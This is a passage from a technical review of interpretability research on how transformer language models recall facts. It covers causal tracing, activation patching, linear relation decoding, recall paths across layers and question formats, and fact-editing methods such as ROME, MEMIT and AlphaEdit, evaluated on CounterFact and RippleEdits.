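2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability falls to $P_*$.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one hidden state $h$ with its clean value. The later layers compute as usual and give the probability $P_{*,h}$.

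The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect of $h$ is the probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after the researcher restores the state at "Needle" in one layer. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so restoring this one vector recovers half of the lost probability.

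Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the largest average indirect effects. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring MLP or attention layers together.

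| What they restored | At which token | Layer | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the subject | Not given | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | About 8 |

The paper's appendix gives a lower figure for the hidden state, equivalent to about 6.5 points. A strong effect near the end of the prompt was expected, because the model computes its answer from the last hidden state there. The effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. It appeared long before the model had to answer and came mainly from the MLP blocks.

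Restoring a hidden state can have a large indirect effect even if the model has not yet recalled the fact at that point. The restored state at "Needle" might contain only the landmark's identity, leaving later layers to recall the city. To check this, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state while keeping the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. This removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but left most of the effect in higher layers. Fixing the attention outputs instead made no such difference. An early-layer state therefore helps only if the MLP blocks above can process it, and by the later layers that processing is finished. This is the study's best evidence that middle-layer MLP blocks are essential to recall.

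Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks hold facts about a subject and retrieve them at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

Individual facts do not always fit this account. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". When it named the place where Madame de Montesson died, the answer depended mainly on "Madame". The model may have been guessing a French city from a French title, which would make the title a surface cue of the kind Saynova and colleagues found in prompts of the same type. A causal trace shows which states lead to the right answer, whether the model recalled it or guessed it.

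### Noise, metrics and windows

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the result depends on the experiment's design. As well as adding noise, they tried replacing the subject with a similar one, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect of restoring these outputs in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was much less distinct. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were restored.

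Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model by producing vectors that never occurred in training. They found signs of this in the earlier task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence about Mary and John. The attention heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that guide these copying heads recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half after noise.

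Noise also removes information that a swap leaves in place. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, for example, preserves the information that the subject is a landmark in a European capital. Some of the higher peak with noise may therefore come from restoring general information about the subject. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results from noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. Meng and colleagues had found similar traces with other kinds of noise, as long as the noise was strong enough. The early site is thus fairly robust to the type of noise, but it stands out much less with a swap.

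The results also depend on how the effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. With swapped subjects, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

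Probability can exaggerate a peak because it does not rise in proportion to the logits. Suppose a model chooses between only two answers, and in the corrupted run the right one is 4 logits behind, which gives it a probability of 0.02. Restoring one state adds 2 logits and raises the probability to 0.12. Restoring another adds 4 logits and raises it to 0.50. The second effect is twice as large in logits but almost five times as large in probability. Probability can also hide components that lower the right answer's probability, because it cannot fall much further when it is already close to zero after the corruption. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring effects by the logit difference, and corrupting prompts by swapping the subject for another wherever suitable pairs exist.

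Their last test examined the effect of restoring several layers together. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers may carry out a computation together that none can do alone, or restoring a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the layers. In either case, the result applies to the group of layers and is not evidence that one MLP block at the centre of the window holds the fact.

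### Later replications

Meng and colleagues found a similar early site in other GPT-style models with up to 20 billion parameters, though early attention played a larger part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. But Niu and colleagues could not distinguish the early site from the late one when they traced grammatical agreement, and they report that the two sites are also indistinguishable in many traces of individual facts.

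In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 100 facts each. The GPT and Llama models mostly followed the original pattern. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token also had a large effect. Blocking early attention there made most Qwen models produce fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts in early attention.

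Another of their tests, however, suggests that the MLP blocks store the fact. Like Meng and colleagues, they restored a hidden state while keeping selected outputs corrupted. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, corrupting the most important MLP layers removed 84% of the restored effect, compared with 8% for the most important attention layers. Choe and colleagues argue that the attention figure is too low because information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer. A simpler explanation is that early attention gathers the words of the subject's name at its last token, and the MLP blocks then use the complete name to recall the fact. At "Needle", the information that the previous word was "Space" is available only through attention. Blocking attention would then prevent recall even if attention stored no facts.

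Results from a different type of model fit this explanation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, some of which generate text by filling in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLP blocks, and a late site, mainly in attention. Early attention contributed too, but less, in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights.

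The pattern is much weaker when the question is spoken. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 that also accepts speech as a sequence of tokens. With written prompts, SpiritLM's traces were nearly identical to those of the original Llama model. With synthetic speech, the indirect effects were far smaller and more spread out, although the MLP and attention blocks still had some effect around the subject.

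Modica and colleagues do not identify the cause. Speech may activate the same recall mechanism less strongly, perhaps because the model represents spoken and written names differently. The method may also contribute. If a spoken name takes up more tokens than a written one, restoring the state at one token might recover less of the name, even if the model recalled the fact in the same way.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a further problem because an MLP layer's output combines those of several experts. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested whether restoring a single expert's contribution was enough. They chose the layer and expert using 128 facts and tested them on another 128. In a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer, restoring the whole output of layer 44 improved the logit difference by 0.90 on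 average, and one expert accounted for about half of that. Substituting the same expert's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect. In Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but the two together did better than other pairs.

Lu and colleagues restored only the outputs at the prompt's last token, so their results concern the late site, not the subject token where Meng and colleagues located factual recall. Even in Qwen3, restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. A strong effect from an MLP layer could therefore come from several experts together, or much of it could come from one.

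Work on ordinary transformers also suggests that recall involves more than one place. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that recalling a fact usually takes several layers, often not adjacent ones, and that most facts have a backup route. This may explain why the layers that tracing identifies are often not the best ones to edit.

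## How a fact is recalled across layers and question formats

Causal tracing finds hidden states that can restore an answer, but it does not explain how the fact gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, investigated this by blocking parts of the computation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They describe recall in three steps. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple", the steps are:

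1. Early MLP blocks add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token, "Music".
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the prompt's last token.
3. Attention heads at the last token read the state at "Music" and extract "Apple".

In this prompt the subject comes before the relation, so the state at "Music" cannot depend on what the prompt asks about the company.

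### The blocking experiments

To find out when information reaches the last token, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero. They stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the largest reductions from blocking earlier layers. The timing is approximate because information can move to an unblocked token before the blocked layers.

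Next they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the subject's last token, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to almost half in the upper layers, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's starting vectors in GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP blocks at that token cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks cut it by less than 30%. The share measures association more than knowledge, since the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

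For the third step, they projected each attention block's output at the last token through the output matrix and checked whether the top token was the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was not just copying the most prominent attribute.

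The attention heads also seem to hold some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Geva and colleagues tested this with starting vectors, not the states that the heads receive, so the percentages are rough.

The three steps describe a common pattern, but about a third of the prompts showed no clear extraction by attention. The GPT-2 XL prompts also appear to be the set in which Saynova and colleagues later found that many answers relied on surface cues. If so, the averages mix recall with guessing.

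### Recall as a linear map

If the subject's state already contains the attribute, extracting it might be a simple operation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation could replace the later layers. Let $s$ be the state at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and $F(s)$ the final state from which the model predicts the answer. They approximated $F$ as

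$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

$W$ is the average Jacobian over eight example subjects, so it describes how small changes in $s$ affect the final state. The vector $b$ is the average of $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$ over the same examples, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian for subject $s_i$. The constant $\beta$ is greater than 1 because $W$ alone underestimates the changes. The map is derived from the model's own computation rather than trained on labels, as a probe is.

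In the main results, which are for GPT-J, the map gave the same answer as the model for most new subjects in 48% of 47 relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers for this relation more than 6% of the time. The map also did worse on the subject's starting vector than on its middle-layer state, which supports the first step that Geva and colleagues describe.

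The researchers also inverted the map to edit the model's answers. To change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar, they computed the change in $s$ that should produce "guitar", applied it, and checked the model's answer. Such edits generally worked best for the relations that the map predicted well. In another test, they tried to mislead GPT-J by stating a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo. GPT-J then gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

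Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why the map works for some relations and not others. In OLMo 3 7B, the map gave the same answer as the model for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They built a readout from prompts like "France is known for", which mention no particular relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to the question about the relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the map's success. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. A relation therefore seems to be linearly decodable largely because its answer is already prominent in the subject's state.

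They also split the map into a constant part, which is the same for every subject, and a part that depends on the subject. On 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for capitals was right 12 times, and it was still right 12 times when they replaced its subject-dependent part with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant part alone never gave the right capital. This fits the three-step account, in which the model gathers information about the subject that it can use for several relations.

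Both studies score only the first token of an answer, which can make the map look better than it is. When OLMo was asked where each of 91 people studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them, so the map could match that token without identifying any particular university.

### Several mechanisms that add up

The three-step account suggests that the relation selects the one relevant attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B. They multiplied each component's output by the output matrix to get its direct contribution to every logit, and split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from. Four kinds of component raised the right answer:

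- **Subject heads** read the subject and raise some of its attributes, even irrelevant ones. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises "basketball".
- **Relation heads** read the relation and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, whatever the subject.
- **Mixed heads** read both and do both jobs.
- **MLP blocks** at the last token raise many possible answers without favouring the right one.

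Suppose, with invented numbers, that for "The capital of France is", subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Paris", "French" and "wine", while relation heads add 2 to those of "Paris", "London" and "Rome". "Paris" then gets 4 and the other four words get 2 each, although neither group of heads singles out "Paris". Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive when several components independently raise the right answer's logit, they differ in which other words they raise, and their sum picks out the right answer more reliably than any of them alone.

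Activation patching between prompts about France and Italy would miss the relation heads, since they do the same thing in both runs.

The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. It mostly measured direct effects on the logits, so it provides little evidence about how components influence one another. Early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

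### Minimal and alternative paths

Additive recall describes what happens at the last token. Hochman and colleagues examined the earlier stage, in which the layers process the subject. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and looked for the layers that a fact needs. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should end with "German", the procedure is:

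1. Freeze the state at Merkel's name after some layer, by copying it into all later layers at that position. Find the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German".
2. Run the same prompt about Bill Gates, which should end with "English", and save the activations at his name.
3. Feed Merkel's starting vectors directly into a later layer, and give the skipped layers Gates's activations. Find the longest jump that preserves "German". In the paper's illustration, jumping into layer 5 gives "English", but jumping into layer 4 works.
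4. Repeat from the output of that layer until the state at the name needs no more processing. In the illustration, the next jump is from layer 4 to layer 8.

Hochman and colleagues call the remaining layers a minimal path. To look for an alternative, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer found in step 1.

| Average result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
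| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Last layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the starting vector as a step, so the main paths contain about 4.9 and 7.0 layers. Layer numbers start at 0. One layer was rarely enough to recall a fact, which is good evidence against each fact being held in a single layer. But two-thirds of Llama's main paths skipped no layers, so the paper's description of recall as "non-contiguous" fits Qwen much better than Llama. On average, the main paths ended within the first quarter of both models, so recall still has a rough location.

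The state at the end of a path was often not enough by itself to recall the fact. When the later layers received that state but all the earlier ones received Gates's activations, Llama failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens must therefore sometimes use the name's representation at intermediate layers too.

An alternative path only has to differ from the main path and may share layers with it, so it is not necessarily a second copy of the fact. In about a third of the prompts, the start of one path could be joined to the end of the other. Hochman and colleagues note that their search tries only the longest jumps and two end points, so it probably misses other paths. They also do not know whether the model uses the deeper paths in normal runs or if these are remnants of training.

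The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received a frozen copy of Merkel's own state instead of Gates's activations, the main paths barely changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, up from 13.93.

### One fact in six question formats

These studies mainly had models complete a sentence or a short list of examples. Models can give inconsistent answers when a prompt is rephrased. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) made a larger change by varying the task across six formats: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true.

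If all six formats draw on one store, a fact that becomes available in one should become available in the others, provided the model can handle them. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first training checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the first at which it does so in any other format, and $E(t)$ the first at which it can handle format $t$ at all. A shared store then predicts

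$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\, E(t)\big)$$

Suppose a model can complete "The capital of France is" from checkpoint 10 and begins to handle multiple-choice questions at checkpoint 15 (the numbers are invented). It should then choose "Paris" in a multiple-choice question about the same fact by checkpoint 15.

Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it failed for 50.3%. Changing the threshold for reliable retrieval made little difference in the smaller model, but a stricter threshold lowered the larger model's failure rate to 33.5%.

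Some of these failures can be explained without assuming that the model stores facts separately for each format. The test counted a format as learned once the model retrieved a quarter of the facts in it. The model may still be learning the format at that point, but the test requires it to retrieve immediately every fact it knows in other formats. Sentence completion had the most failures (68%), perhaps partly because a prompt such as "The capital city of France is" has correct continuations other than "Paris", as the earlier work on factual prompts found.

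The direction of transfer also suggests a simpler explanation. Facts that the model could already retrieve by completing a sentence appeared on time in the other formats in 62 to 94% of cases. Excluding true-or-false judgements, the figure was only 3 to 42% for facts it could retrieve in either multiple-choice format. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so the model could use a weakly learned fact in a shared store to answer a multiple-choice question but not an open one.

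A separate statistical test modelled the log-probability of the right answer as the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format. This sum did not fit the data at any checkpoint. In the final language model, the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variation, compared with 35% for the fact and 39% for differences between wordings. A shared store could still produce some of this interaction if learning a fact well raises the log-probability more in some formats than in others.

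### Searching for parameters tied to one format

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for such combinations in the parameters of four OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. For each fact and format, they trained a mask $m$ that selects a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{nec}} + L_{\text{suff}} + L_{\text{spec}} + \beta L_{\text{spar}}$$

Let $p$ be the normal probability of the right answer's first token, and $p_{\text{off}}$ its probability with the selected components switched off. For the target fact $f$ and format $t$, the necessity loss is

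$$L_{\text{nec}} = \big(p_{\text{off}}(f,t) - \tau\big)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the probability of a correct guess, such as 0.25 with four options. It is smallest when switching off the components reduces the model to guessing.

The sufficiency loss tests whether the components carry enough information to recover the answer. The researchers replace the subject with meaningless letters such as "xx", insert the selected components' activations from the original prompt, and measure the new probability $p_{\text{patch}}$:

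$$L_{\text{suff}} = \big(p_{\text{patch}}(f,t) - p(f,t)\big)^2$$

The specificity loss penalises side effects on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats:

$$L_{\text{spec}} = \underset{f' \ne f}{\text{mean}}\big(p_{\text{off}}(f',t) - p(f',t)\big)^2 + \sum_{t' \ne t}\big(p_{\text{off}}(f,t') - p(f,t')\big)^2 + \dots$$

The omitted terms apply the same rule to patching, which should not restore those other answers. Finally, $L_{\text{spar}}$ keeps the selection small.

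The researchers tested the masks on wordings not used in training. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the selected components lowered accuracy on the target fact and format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Patching restored 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off the components lowered accuracy on the target by 10 to 93% and changed accuracy on the other formats and facts by at most 2%.

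Elhelo and colleagues considered whether the formats might share a store but read from it through separate components. Switching off the store should then harm the fact in every format, and switching off a component that reads from it should harm every fact in that component's format. Switching off the selected components had neither effect. But the specificity loss penalises those effects, so the search would not select a shared store even if one existed. The results show that some components matter for a particular fact in a particular format, but they do not rule out shared components for that fact.

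The small overlap between masks has a similar weakness as evidence. In the main experiment, the masks for different formats could not share components. Without that rule, masks for the same fact still shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets. A better baseline would be the overlap between two searches for the same fact in the same format. If those also found largely different neurons, the small overlap between formats would be weak evidence that the model uses different neurons for each format. Elhelo and colleagues suggest this test but leave it for future work.

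Their experiment with written reasoning is more informative, because the masks had not been trained on it. They asked Gemma 2 9B which country landmarks are in. Switching off the components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging components from another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11 to 31% with reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to use components that a direct answer does not need, which may help explain why reasoning recovered so many facts in Calderon and colleagues' study.

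### Whether facts still have a location

A transformer can answer questions about a fact in several formats without storing the fact separately for each one. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built a one-layer transformer whose MLP block contains a fixed store of fact triples. They trained only the attention weights on a new format, in which the model sees two subjects with their answers, infers the relation, and answers for a third subject. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. Because the researchers built the store into the model, the result doesn't show whether large language models learn to recall facts this way.

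The wording of a question can affect whether a model recalls a fact or copies one from the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as "the capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. In Qwen3-14B, changing the question to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. A component needed for recall with one wording might therefore have no effect with another, because the model is copying from the prompt.

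There is strong evidence against the idea that a single MLP layer holds a fact and supplies it to every question. Attention heads hold part of some mappings, and the model usually needs several layers to process the subject. The evidence that question formats share no store at all is weaker, because both of Elhelo and colleagues' main tests can find differences between formats even when a shared store exists.

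The evidence supports localisation only as a claim about a particular model, question format and intervention. In GPT-2 XL, for example, early MLP blocks contribute most of the subject's attributes when the model completes a sentence. To show that those blocks store facts for general use, researchers would have to choose components using sentence completion alone, switch them off, and find that the model also fails to recall the same facts in open and multiple-choice questions but still recalls other facts.

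## Editing facts as a test of localisation

Researchers can test a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the fact, as well as by switching components off. If the weights that causal tracing points to store the Space Needle's location, changing them should make the model place the landmark in another city and alter little else. Researchers also need to try the same change in other layers, because if it works equally well there, its success is no reason to think the fact is stored in the traced layer rather than the others.

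### ROME's rank-one update

After their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for this test. ROME changes only $W$, the second matrix of a single MLP block, and treats $W$ as a memory that links keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the activity of the block's neurons at the subject's last token, averaged over short random texts that end with the subject's name. The value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. ROME finds it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues a prompt such as "The Space Needle is a".

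Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training left $W$ at the least-squares solution, so that

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should keep the error $\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2$ as small as possible while satisfying the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, the minimum satisfies

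$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^\top$ gives $\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Substituting this into the constraint determines $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. $C$ is proportional to the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean). Nobody has a list of a model's original keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions common among existing keys.

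Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, and the key (1,0) returns (0,1) but should return (1,1). The missing part is (1,0), so the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.8, 0.6) is similar to the edited key, and its value shifts by (0.8, 0), four-fifths of the intended change. Edits affect subjects with similar keys in the same way, so changing the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model might also change the locations of other Seattle landmarks.

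### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

ROME edits one fact in one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It replaces ROME's strict constraint with a compromise that minimises the total error on old and new associations. For new keys $K_1$ and values $V_1$, the update to one layer is

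$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of the existing keys multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT works upwards through the layers. The first of six supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on.

AlphaEdit adds stronger protection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, multiply the update by a projection matrix $P$, which removes every direction that a sample of existing keys $K_0$ uses. The edited matrix then returns the old values for those keys:

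$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the two-dimensional example, protecting the key (0.8, 0.6) restricts the update to the perpendicular direction, (0.6, −0.8). If we ignore AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates, the new update is the column (1,0) times the row (1, −1.33). It corrects (1,0) and leaves the value of (0.8, 0.6) unchanged, but it shifts the value of (0,1) by (−1.33, 0), whereas ROME left that value unchanged. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate in practice. A large sample uses almost every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues treat the least-used directions as unused.

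### Measuring an edit with CounterFact

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for an editor to insert. Three scores measure each edit:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the true one on the prompt used for editing.
- **Generalisation** is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt.
- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true answer stays more probable than the new one. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, for example, the Louvre should still be in Paris.

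The table gives the results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. The scores are lenient, though, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the true one. With ROME, the new answer's probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the editing prompt but 62.7 on paraphrases.

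Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where the effects in tracing were largest. They took this to confirm that the middle MLP blocks store facts. But both results are averages over many facts, and they could agree even if tracing a particular fact didn't help predict where to edit it.

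### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the rewrite score is

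$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

which is 1 for a complete success. If editing works best where a model stores the fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so once the layer was known, tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

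These figures slightly understate tracing's value, because ROME scored so well in most layers that there was little variation within them for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The poor results in the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But the conclusion does not depend on these high scores. It also held for paraphrases and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, and for other tasks such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

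Causal tracing may fail to find where a model stores a fact, since it tests hidden states and not weights. Alternatively, tracing may be right, but an edit can override the fact from a different layer. ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer, so the edit works wherever later layers respond to such a vector, even if the original fact came from different weights.

The second reading better explains why ROME succeeds in nearly every layer. Hase and colleagues lean towards it and suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. Hochman and colleagues, who found that recall takes several steps and often has a backup route, propose that an edit succeeds by changing any step that recall needs. If an edit can override a fact from almost any layer, however, its success does not show that the edited layer stored the fact, so it does not support tracing's results.

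Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reach the same conclusion for edits to hidden states. They searched for the best edit at each location and found a case where edits at random locations worked as well as adjusting the whole model. The edit may create a route that the model does not normally use, as with the dormant directions that can make a swap between two runs succeed. The argument that MLP blocks store facts must therefore rest on other evidence, such as the experiments that froze the blocks' outputs.

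### Reversed questions and implied facts

A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also stop naming it as a landmark in Seattle, but a model edited with ROME does not. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need two separate edits, and MEMIT has the same limitation. This is a case of the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" cannot answer a question that starts from B. The edit does not carry over because ROME's key comes from the name "Space Needle", and a prompt about Seattle produces a different key. The failure is weak evidence against the chosen location, because unedited models also have more trouble with reversed questions.

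An edit should also change facts that depend on the edited one. The RippleEdits benchmark tests these ripple effects with several kinds of question. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates these kinds with a change to the musician Prince's sibling. The table matches those examples with scores from *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 separate edits.

| Question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
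|---|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 26% | 48% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | 0% | 0% |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name)? | 13% | 100% |

Even these scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that 31.9% of the benchmark's questions about implied facts have answers that appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by repeating the new object. But copying would also have answered the second question in the table, and neither method got any questions of that type right. This is probably because both methods write the change for keys that come from the subject's name. The question doesn't mention Prince, and by the time the model has worked out who founded the label, it may already be past the edited layers.

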